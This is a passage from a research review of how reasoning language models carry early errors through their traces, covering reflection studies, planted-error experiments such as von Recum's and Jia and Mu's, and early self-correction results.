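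| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600 tokens) | 63.1% (21,800 tokens) | 71.3% (7,500 tokens) |

These gains are not clear proof that early wrong turns cause the failures. A trace still going at 10,000 tokens may give no answer at all, so GUARD may help partly by getting the model to answer in time, which is useful but does not undo an early error. When the researchers switched off the late stopping rule on the 7B model, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above ordinary generation. Removing one of the three continuations lowered accuracy by less, between 2.7 and 5.5 points.

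### Second looks after a first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going to check it or try another method. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate final answer. The text between one candidate answer and the next counted as a reflection.

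More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Corrective reflections, which turn a wrong answer into a right one, usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer used between a sixth and almost half of the tokens, yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first ones.

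The 2% figure understates how often the models repaired wrong answers, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. A fairer measure divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. By this measure, the models repaired a net 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers, averaged over the five benchmarks. The figure is net because some right answers also became wrong. The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. The table compares four of the models on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, whose problems are mostly easier.

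| Model | AIME 2024, first → final accuracy | Net share repaired | MATH500, first → final accuracy | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4% → 78.5% | 9% | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 52.1% | none | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% |

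The same model can thus repair most of its wrong first answers on one benchmark and almost none on another, but the high rates are probably inflated. People who checked 426 of the extracted candidates judged about 94% to be correct extractions. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer, it looks like an error that the model later repaired. On MATH500, where as few as 5% of first answers were wrong, such misreadings could account for many of the apparent repairs. They matter much less on the AIME, where the repair rate is low for all eight models.

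The study has a larger limitation: it counts only revisions made after the first candidate answer. If the baker's trace corrects its misreading at line 4 and then gives 10 as its first answer, the study records a correct first answer and no repair. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,676 after it, so the study leaves out revisions in nearly three quarters of the text. A model might repair many early premises there, and the results would not include them. Kang and colleagues do show that, at least on hard problems, a wrong premise that has lasted long enough to produce an answer will usually survive the checking that follows.

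### Training on traces with more second looks

Kang and colleagues investigated why models trained on long, reflective traces do better if reflections rarely correct anything. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six training sets. To build the sets, they took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after the first candidate answer for one set, after the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems.

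Models trained on the longest version of the traces from Qwen3-8B scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later revision for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later revision accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. The researchers suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

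These traces had been selected for repeatedly reaching the right answer, so they contained few corrections for a model to imitate. Kang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that contained a correction and another that only confirmed a right answer. They trained models on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% corrective traces. Across these mixtures, accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points, with no clear trend, and the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

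That last figure is close to an observed repair rate, although it is measured per candidate answer, not per step. It is low, and training models to imitate corrections did not raise it, possibly because they also learn to imitate the wrong answer that precedes each correction. Reinforcement learning barely improved revision either in the two pairs of models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 points in the 32B model, while the contribution of later revision grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

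### Right answers that a trace abandons

A model that keeps reasoning can also lose a correct answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* describes a 7B model that had to compute the wavelength of light emitted when a hydrogen atom drops from its 100th energy level to its 99th. The model correctly got 4.49 centimetres, but then wrote that an atom could not emit such a long wave and spent the rest of the trace looking for a mistake in its units and constants. With GUARD, the model wrote "Wait," at the same point, estimated how wavelength grows at high energy levels, and kept its answer.

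In another example, a 1.5B model set up a geometry problem correctly but treated the large numbers in its equations as a sign of error and abandoned the method. With GUARD, it continued and reached the correct answer, 113. In the successful trace as printed, the model miscalculates a product as 10,892,000, then continues with the correct value, 10,890,000, without mentioning the change, which is a small case of silent bypass.

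Both failures began with the kind of doubt that would have corrected the baker's trace. Writing "this doesn't seem right" helps only when the premise is wrong, so simply making models question themselves more often could improve their reasoning or make it worse.

In mathematics, repair seems to outweigh this harm slightly. Final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark that Kang and colleagues studied, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. When they made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. A less strict rule, which allowed up to three candidate answers on problems where a classifier predicted that reflection would help, reduced accuracy by 2.9 points and token use by about a quarter.

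However, right answers are less stable than these averages suggest. In the regeneration experiment by Iwase and colleagues, more than half of the right answers changed to wrong ones in the worst case. Some of the traces had probably not reached the answer before the researchers cut them, so not every such change means the model abandoned an answer it had already worked out.

### Backtracking and late evidence

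Salimi and colleagues had an AI judge score eight models' reasoning traces step by step on AbductionBench, a collection of tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the cause of a software fault. Around the middle of the trace, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty were both more common when the answer was wrong. This pattern may mean that backtracking doesn't usually repair errors, but it could also arise if backtracking helped on every question. The researchers compared right and wrong traces within each dataset, but the questions in a dataset still vary in difficulty, and a model may backtrack more because a question is hard.

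The earliest difference between right and wrong traces was in unresolved contradictions, which were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. In the three strongest models compared this way, traces committed to an answer halfway through on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. This doesn't fit a simple theory that models fail because they commit too soon. Wrong traces were much less likely to keep the correct explanation under consideration. However, the judge had the correct answer when it scored this, and the researchers did not systematically check the judge's reliability.

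In another AbductionBench task, the model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It gets 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a suspect after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Based on the published accuracies, about 326 first answers were wrong, so the models corrected roughly 2% of them.

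This looks like a very clear case of early commitment, since the evidence against the first answer arrives after the model has given it, though a model that knows little about the groups also has no better answer to switch to. Final accuracy averaged about 20%, and the benchmark does not include a version of this task with all the evidence given at once, which would show how many cases the models could have solved. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of episodes and was never right. Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum in one model where it can't be switched off, so reasoning models might revise more.

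### Failures that show early and failures that build up

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose two kinds of failed traces, whereas every study so far has treated them as one population. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and later text adds little information about whether it will fail. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and signs of failure accumulate until the end of the trace.

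To tell them apart, the researchers computed entropy and four related measures from the probabilities of each token. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the first 128 tokens of a trace, then from the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and compared each result with a prediction from the whole trace. If some early portion predicted failure better than the whole, they called the failures committed and the length of the best portion the commitment point. Of 23 combinations of model and test material, 14 were classed as committed and nine as persistent. The same model could show both types, as GPT-OSS-20B did with committed failure on MATH500 and persistent uncertainty on the much easier GSM8K.

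The evidence for two distinct kinds is weak. Thoria and colleagues report that an early portion scored higher than the whole trace in all 14 committed combinations, but they had defined committed combinations as those where this happened. Choosing the best of several early portions also favours an early portion by chance, and its average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong early signal also need not mean that the model has committed to anything. On a hard question, a model may be uncertain from the first line, which would make failure predictable early even if the decisive mistake came much later.

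The distinction would matter for majority voting, because a model that commits to the same wrong path every time will keep giving the same wrong answer, and the vote will select it. Thoria and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions with three models, one of which they had classed as committed. For all three, agreement among 15 attempts predicted failure far better than token probabilities did, with scores of about 0.78 against 0.42. So even the committed model's wrong answers tended to differ between attempts. Combining the two signals improved the prediction slightly, by 0.026 to 0.045.

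### Separating the error from the difficulty

Models make more early errors on hard problems and also get more of those problems wrong, so early errors and wrong answers would occur together even if one didn't cause the other. Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong traces on the same problem, which helps address this but can't show that a particular step caused the failure. Showing that requires changing the step while keeping the problem the same.

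*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) reports both kinds of study on grid-based logic puzzles. First, GPT-5-mini labelled 750 traces by DeepSeek V3.2, using the researchers' own categories of error. One category was premature commitment, in which the model adopts a provably wrong arrangement and keeps it for at least three steps. It appeared in 32% of the 455 traces that failed. In Flow Free, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, it rose from 14% of all traces on easy puzzles to 48% on hard ones, as expected from the confounding effect of difficulty.

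They then tested the cause on two puzzles. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands, and in Undead, the player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, including around mirrors, matches the clues. DeepSeek V3.2 had to continue from either about the first 15% of a correct solution or a wrong branch that began at the first move and stopped before it broke any obvious rule.

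| Puzzle and difficulty | Solved from a correct opening | Solved from a wrong opening |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, easy | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Bridges, medium | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Bridges, hard | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Undead, easy | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Undead, medium | 44.0% | 26.0% |
| Undead, hard | 9.0% | 0.0% |

A correct opening did not help DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 94%, 88% and 40% of the Bridges puzzles at the three levels with no opening at all. Its scores therefore fell because the opening was wrong, not because it lost the help of a correct one. However, the researchers supplied the wrong opening, and the model may have taken it as part of the task, so the figures may not match what happens after a model makes its own mistake.

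With the same model and the same kind of error, the wrong opening made no difference on easy Bridges puzzles but cut the success rate almost in half on medium ones. On a small board, a wrong branch soon leads to a contradiction, and the model has little to undo. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that on a larger board the model has to search further and undo more. This could also explain why the models in Kang's study seemed to repair so many wrong answers on MATH500 and so few on the AIME.

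The experiment also showed that how often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Repeated reasoning appeared in 33% of failed traces, but adding it to a correct opening had no statistically clear effect. Forgetting a rule of the puzzle appeared in only 4%, yet a single planted violation lowered the success rate by about 11 points on both puzzles. On Bridges, a grid that contradicted the list of moves did less damage than an illegal move recorded in both. The model could find the contradiction by comparing the grid with the list, but to find the illegal move it had to check the position against the rules.

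Maniparambil and colleagues also tried to prevent premature commitment on 50 medium and 50 hard Bridges puzzles by adding to the prompt. The nine additions they tested included advice to plan ahead, an instruction to backtrack from dead ends, and worked examples of recovery from a wrong move. None significantly raised the success rate above the plain prompt's 60%. The best, a short example of recovery, reached 61%. The success rate on hard puzzles fell from 40% to 28% with the one-sentence instruction to backtrack.

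## Experiments that plant an error and watch for recovery

Researchers can test whether an early error causes a wrong answer by planting the error in a reasoning trace. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023, and several teams have done it since. Some models recovered from nearly every planted error, while others lost most of their accuracy when a single number was changed. But the teams planted very different kinds of errors, and their problems varied widely in difficulty.

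### The basic design

Researchers start with a trace, usually one that led to the right answer. They alter one part of it and delete everything after that point. The model then continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it, and the researchers check its final answer. For example, a correct trace of the baker problem might begin, "Half of 80 is 40, so 40 rolls are left at noon." A researcher could change the second 40 to 60, delete the rest and let the model continue. If the model builds on the error, it will answer 15 instead of 10.

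A model that gives a wrong answer after an error is planted might have failed on that problem anyway, so many studies use only problems that the model has already solved. This makes failures easier to attribute to the planted error, but it leaves out the problems on which the model is most likely to make errors of its own.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the planted text must be placed inside the model's reasoning, because the model may treat text in the user's message as part of the question. Companies generally don't let outsiders write into the reasoning of commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, many with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

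### Changing the answer

Liao and colleagues report one of the largest drops in accuracy. They took correct examples of the short solution a model writes after it finishes reasoning. They removed the lines that stated the final answer and replaced the answer with a number 1 or 10 away wherever else it appeared. They then had the model continue a new trace that opened with this text and the word "Alternatively". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly 94.8% of the time when the correct number was left in place, but only 28.5% of the time when it was altered. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

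The altered number is the answer itself, and the steps leading to it are intact. The experiment is like taking a complete, correct trace of the baker problem and changing "ten are left" to "eleven are left". It tests a planted conclusion more than a planted premise, because no later step has to build on the number and the model can go wrong simply by copying it.

The smaller model seems to have copied a lot. It wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the altered solution, compared with about 8,100 for Qwen3-8B. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-8B when the supplied number was right and less accurate when the number was wrong, as one would expect from a model that mostly repeats what it is given.

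Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) show in *Process or Result?* that a planted error can distort a model's later reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The researchers changed one digit of the product in its trace, then gave the trace back to the model in the prompt, introduced as its previous thought. R1 redid the multiplication correctly until the last addition, where it wrote a false sum that matched the altered product.

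In the same study, R1 adopted an altered digit in all six word problems tested, and o3-mini in none. R1 still adopted it in about two thirds of cases when told in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored. But six problems is a small sample, and the trace was in the prompt, where R1 may have treated it as information from the user. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites other evidence that models reading a chain of reasoning tend to follow its final answer, and that small models do so most.

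### Wrong openings that models wrote

Openings that a model actually wrote provide better evidence about premises. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and ended the first step where the model first wrote "Alternatively". They made the model answer immediately after that step, then compared this answer with the full trace's final answer. On problems that the model got right only some of the time, final accuracy was 40 points lower when the first-step answer was wrong. The correlation between first-step and final correctness was 0.60.

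These figures come from unaltered traces, so they don't show that the first step caused the failure. Problem difficulty explains some of the correlation, although the gap was still 33 points among the easier problems and 43 among the hardest. A more serious limitation is that a wrong answer after the first step doesn't necessarily mean the step contains an error, because the model may have reasoned soundly but not yet finished. In that case, the gap partly reflects the fact that a model that is nearly done after one step usually gets the problem right.

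Liao and colleagues then built a benchmark called LaBoR, in which models have to continue from a bad first step. They began with 667 first steps that the 7B model had written for competition problems, and kept the 495 that led to a wrong answer when the model had to respond at once. They had the 7B model and a 14B model from the same family continue from each one, and dropped 194 steps as too easy to recover from because at least one of the two models reached the right answer. From the remaining 301 they kept one per problem, which left 53.

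Even these selected openings lowered scores only modestly. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points compared with solving the same problems from scratch, or about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. These losses are far smaller than the 34 and 66 points that models lost when the researchers changed the answer. However, the problems are so hard that even the best model solved only 47.2% of them, so the other models' scores had little room to fall. People marked the errors in only two of the 53 openings, and some of the rest may be unfinished rather than wrong.

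Two of the eight models were made by further training the same 32B parent model. They solved more problems than the parent when they started from scratch, but their scores fell by about 9.5 points when they were given the bad openings, while the parent's fell by 3.7. This difference may be due to chance because there were so few problems, but larger studies have also found that better solvers aren't always better at recovering.

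Openings can still be useful for deciding which traces to finish. Liao and colleagues had models write 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem, scored them with another model trained to rate mathematical steps, and completed only the best 16. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over all 64, or slightly more so, and used less than 30% of the tokens. A vote over 16 randomly chosen traces might also come close, so this result alone isn't strong evidence that openings decide the outcome. Scoring only the first 256 tokens gave worse results, which suggests that a trace's quality often isn't apparent that early.

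### Reasoning about the wrong question

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted much longer passages, always at the very start of the reasoning. They used four kinds:

- rambling with no content
- a trace for an unrelated question
- a trace for a slightly altered version of the question
- a trace for the right question that contained mistakes and ended in a wrong answer

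They tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming.

The researchers first showed the models each passage and asked whether it was helpful, for instance whether it addressed the question. The larger models recognised unrelated passages almost perfectly. All the models were bad at recognising mistaken solutions, and worse at this than at solving the same problems themselves. When the researchers inserted the passages into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of passage, by up to 92% of its original level. Unrelated passages were among the most harmful, even though the larger models had recognised them so reliably.

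The altered questions come closest to an early misreading. In one, the problem asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the planted trace works out the value of a similar polynomial at 6. Planting a full trace of this kind did severe damage, but planting only the first tenth did much less. This fits the idea that a misreading becomes harder to repair as more steps depend on it. But the full trace also states a final answer, so the model is given a conclusion along with the premise.

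Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering. When Yang and colleagues planted only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 failed responses from the 70B model. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the planted text. In 29, it stopped to check its work at least once, but it checked only details of its current reasoning and never whether it was solving the right problem.

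Telling the models to look for mistakes changed their accuracy very little. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a mistaken solution or a full trace of an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 models. They cut off a reasoning trace that had led to a right answer and added the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models normally solved in every attempt, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the most accurate of them on ordinary mathematics tests, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Every model recovered less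 often on a set of problems chosen for it individually, which could include harder ones.

The interruption did the most harm at the start of the trace, before the model had written anything. This seems odd because the opening usually does little work beyond restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test but kept the model's first paragraph. Recovery rose above 83.5% for all models except two, which improved but stayed below 60%.

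The restatement added no information, since the question was already in the prompt, but it seems to have given the models something in their own reasoning to return to. A misreading removes this protection because the restatement itself is wrong, as in line 1 of the baker's trace.

### Single errors in problems that models can solve

The most optimistic results come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026). They tested nine reasoning models on 600 olympiad problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They intervened in seven ways at five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Two interventions were meant to be harmless, a correct next step from another model and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph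 from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated trace.

Each model then continued from that point eight times, and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its answers were right. Scores were close to perfect in most conditions, but lower for early interventions and for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

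Some of the planted errors may have been too weak. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number. Von Recum and colleagues' example of a "wrong" step for this problem restates that condition correctly. Their example of an invented fact is false. It claims that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front, but the model corrected this at once by comparing it with the question.

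The scores were also not all high. In a further experiment on the logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" after each intervention. This raised the average score by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening planted 10% of the way through, so the average without "Wait" can't have been above 79.5%. Adding it after a wrong step raised the average by less than one point, probably because the models already recovered almost every time.

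Models often needed extra text to recover. For eight of the nine models compared on length, a wrong step made the rest of the trace 9% to 32% longer, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it 53% to 665% longer. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote several times as much after every intervention, including the correct step, so its figures are little help in measuring how much text an error adds.

The paraphrase lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted errors. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to fewer expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". These appear in about 15% of sentences in an undisturbed trace, and more often in the few sentences after most interventions. They appeared in only 7% of sentences in the paraphrased text, and the models continued in the same confident style. Early paraphrasing shortened the traces of four models by about 60%.

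Doubt may therefore help a model recover, but a different model wrote the paraphrase, so the vocabulary, sentence length and structure changed too. To isolate the effect of doubt, the researchers would have to delete only the doubtful sentences. They found that doubt was slightly more common in the traces that recovered, which weakly supports their explanation.

### Harder tasks, more propagation

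Jia and Mu's results lie between these extremes and help explain them. They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model that writes out its steps when asked. They altered one step in solutions that had reached the right answer, then checked whether the error led to a wrong answer. It did in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

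Jia and Mu acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because they did not use the same kind of error throughout. On GSM8K they changed numbers and operators, while on the other two they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. False statements may be more misleading than changed numbers and operators. To test this, they planted both kinds of error in GSM8K and in the multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

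| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more often on the harder task. In a statistical model that Jia and Mu fitted to all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for only 0.8%. The table doesn't support quite so large a gap, because the kind of error made a difference of 46 points on the hard arithmetic task. Errors seem to do the most damage when the task is hard and the language model needs the altered part for its next calculation.

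Gemma corrected large numerical errors about as often as small ones, even though large errors might have been easier to spot. On multistep arithmetic, it propagated the error in 68.1% of cases when 1 was added to a number and in 66.4% when the number was doubled.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people rechecked a sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases that an automatic rule had counted as propagation. They judged that in 40% of them the model had ignored the error and answered correctly. In a small random sample, they found propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The three benchmarks still rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

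On GSM8K, recovery almost always took the form of silent bypass. Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, and openly corrected it in 1.6%. In one logic problem, the planted step claimed that "not(True)" is true. The model evaluated the same expression as false in its next line, got the right answer and made no comment. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something similar in reasoning models, which often gave a correct final answer after an injected error had corrupted the trace. High recovery on easy problems may thus show that a model barely needs its written steps, rather than that it checks them well. (This also limits how useful such traces are for monitoring.)

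A probe on the model's activations around the planted error predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the error would propagate. But Jia and Mu could rarely change the outcome by pushing the activations in the directions the probe had identified. Even at the strongest setting, this changed the outcome in only 14 of the 57 cases where the error had propagated.

They ran the same test on two other models. The table gives the share of planted errors that propagated.

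| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors on all three sets. The reasoning model propagated far fewer on the harder two, which Jia and Mu credit to reinforcement learning. But the model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so any benefit from reinforcement learning came indirectly, through those traces. The researchers also planted its errors in the numbered solution that it writes after it has finished reasoning. By then it had already worked out the answer and may have needed only to refer back to it, so the result is little evidence of how it handles errors at the start of its reasoning.

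### Continuing from a longer stretch of wrong reasoning

An altered step is a single wrong line in an otherwise sound trace, whereas in natural failures the model may already have written pages that depend on the mistake. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by giving one model the partial trace of another, usually weaker one. They cut the trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and kept the cases where the original model's answer at that point was wrong. The second model then either answered immediately or continued reasoning first. The table shows the ranges across pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions.

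| Part of the trace supplied | What the stronger model did | Right answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | Answered at once | 21–34% | 28–51% |
| First 20% | Continued reasoning | 43–68% | 15–33% |
| First 80% | Answered at once | 16–25% | 50–66% |
| First 80% | Continued reasoning | 26–50% | 30–57% |

The stronger model clearly did better when it could reason further. But the more of the faulty trace it received, the more often it repeated the weaker model's answer. When it received 80% of the trace and had to answer without further reasoning, it did no better than random guessing among the four options. Results on MMLU-Pro, a larger and broader test, followed the same pattern.

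Some of the decline comes from which questions remained. A weaker model that is wrong after 20% of its trace may just not have finished, while one that is still wrong after 80% is probably facing a hard question. The stronger model might have done worse on those questions anyway. The comparison between answering at once and continuing doesn't have this problem, since both conditions used the same questions and partial traces.

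Von Recum and colleagues also swapped models after an intervention 30% of the way through a trace, but they used problems that every model could solve. Recovery hardly depended on which of three models had written the beginning. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, and the 1.5B model in 65% to 68%. Ballon and colleagues' much lower rates come from harder questions, where the weaker model had made an error without any intervention.

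Earlier errors can also do harm without serving as premises. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies long tasks in which the model receives the plan and all the knowledge it needs, and only has to carry out the steps. Models became more likely to make new mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The paper also reports that making models larger did not reduce this effect. In the compounding argument's terms, the error rate e rises after each error.

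Asking the model to verify its own work did not fully remove the effect, but hiding old errors helped. Gemma3 12B performed considerably better when it could read only its most recent turns. This works only if each step depends on little besides the previous one, so it would not suit a proof or a long derivation. Models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning.

### Why the results differ

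The studies agree better once their planted text and their problems stand side by side.

| Study | Planted text | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | One step in the model's own trace, or a paraphrase | Solved by every model | Near-perfect recovery in most conditions |
| Jia and Mu | One altered step | Solved by the tested model | Gemma propagated 3.9% to 40.9% of errors |
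| Li and Goyal | Opening of a trace for another question | Solved by all 15 models every time | 29% to 98% recovery in mathematics |
| Liao and colleagues, LaBoR | Opening from a small model that led to a wrong answer | Hard competition problems | Accuracy up to 11.4 points lower |
| Liao and colleagues, altered answer | Correct solution with the answer changed | AIME problems | Accuracy 34 and 66 points lower |
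| Yang and colleagues | Part or all of an unhelpful trace | Five benchmarks | Up to 92% of accuracy lost |
| Ballon and colleagues | 20% to 80% of another model's trace | Unsolved by that model so far | 26% to 68% correct after more reasoning on GPQA |

The difficulty of the problem explains much of the difference in recovery. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved, and recovery was almost complete. Jia and Mu also used solved problems, but error propagation still rose with difficulty. Maniparambil and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted wrong openings in easy and hard puzzles. A model can ignore a bad step if it can solve the problem again from the beginning, but it may not be able to do that if it barely solved the problem the first time.

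The plausibility of the inserted text is a less reliable guide to whether a model will recover. Models usually discarded a paragraph about the American Civil War inserted into their work on an algebra problem. Yet traces for unrelated questions, which are just as irrelevant, did some of the worst damage in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Length and placement probably account for the difference, since Yang and colleagues' passage was longer and came before the model had written anything, while von Recum and colleagues inserted theirs after the model had begun work on the right question.

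The evidence on whether early or late errors do more harm looks contradictory. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors a quarter of the way through the solution propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues, and Li and Goyal, also found early interventions more harmful. But in Ballon and colleagues' experiment, the models did worst when they took over late.

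"Late" means opposite things in these designs. When researchers alter one step of a sound trace, a late alteration follows a lot of correct work that the model can use to recover, whereas a late cut in a faulty trace gives the model more faulty work. Both results make sense if recovery depends on how much sound and how much faulty reasoning the prefix contains. They don't fit a constant repair rate, which would make early errors the most likely to be corrected. Jia and Mu found the reverse, with propagation rising from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more did, although problems with longer solutions may also be harder.

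Training also affects recovery, in ways that ordinary benchmark scores don't capture. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small models on traces with correct answers from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers poorly, recovered less often than the others, even though their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then improved their recovery by 15% to 29% and closed the gap. Kang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning barely improved revision after a first answer, but revising a finished solution is a different task from returning to the right question.

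### Planted errors and natural ones

A model's own errors could be harder for it to correct than planted ones. A model makes an error because it assigns that continuation a high probability, and whatever led it to misread the question may still affect it when it rereads what it wrote. By contrast, it may have assigned a planted step a very low probability and might never have written it. Researchers have also usually confirmed that the model can solve the problems in which they plant errors, whereas natural errors are most common in problems it can't solve reliably.

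Planted errors are also easier to recover from because of their timing. In most of these experiments, the model continues immediately after the altered step, so it has only one line to withdraw. In the baker's trace, the first visible evidence against the misreading appears at line 4, after two more lines have built on it.

Other features of the experiments make recovery harder than usual. Some experiments insert a reasoning trace from an unrelated question, and some alter the answer at the end of a correct solution. Models rarely make either error on their own, so low recovery in these experiments may have little bearing on ordinary mistakes.

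The closest comparison for a model's own errors is the regeneration experiment by Iwase and colleagues, in which models often returned to the same wrong answer. By contrast, von Recum and colleagues report almost complete recovery after a single planted step, but the two studies used different problems. A fairer test would use the same problems to compare a model's recovery from its own wrong step and from a planted one at the same point in the trace.

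## Whether models recognise their own errors, and how training changes this

A model that carries a wrong premise to the end may be unable to recognise the error, or it may have that ability but not use it. The first problem calls for a more capable model, but a prompt or a little extra training might fix the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have asked models to review their own work, told them where the mistake is, or presented a model's mistake as someone else's.

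### Finding an error and fixing it

Many early experiments that reported promising results for self-correction used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 with and without the key on 200 GSM8K questions. Its accuracy before any revision was 95.5%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the key to keep GPT-4 from changing right answers, but fell to 91.5% after one review without the key and 89.0% after two.

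Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking for a review may also have caused some of the drop in accuracy by implying that something was wrong. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was prompted to verify the answer and explain.

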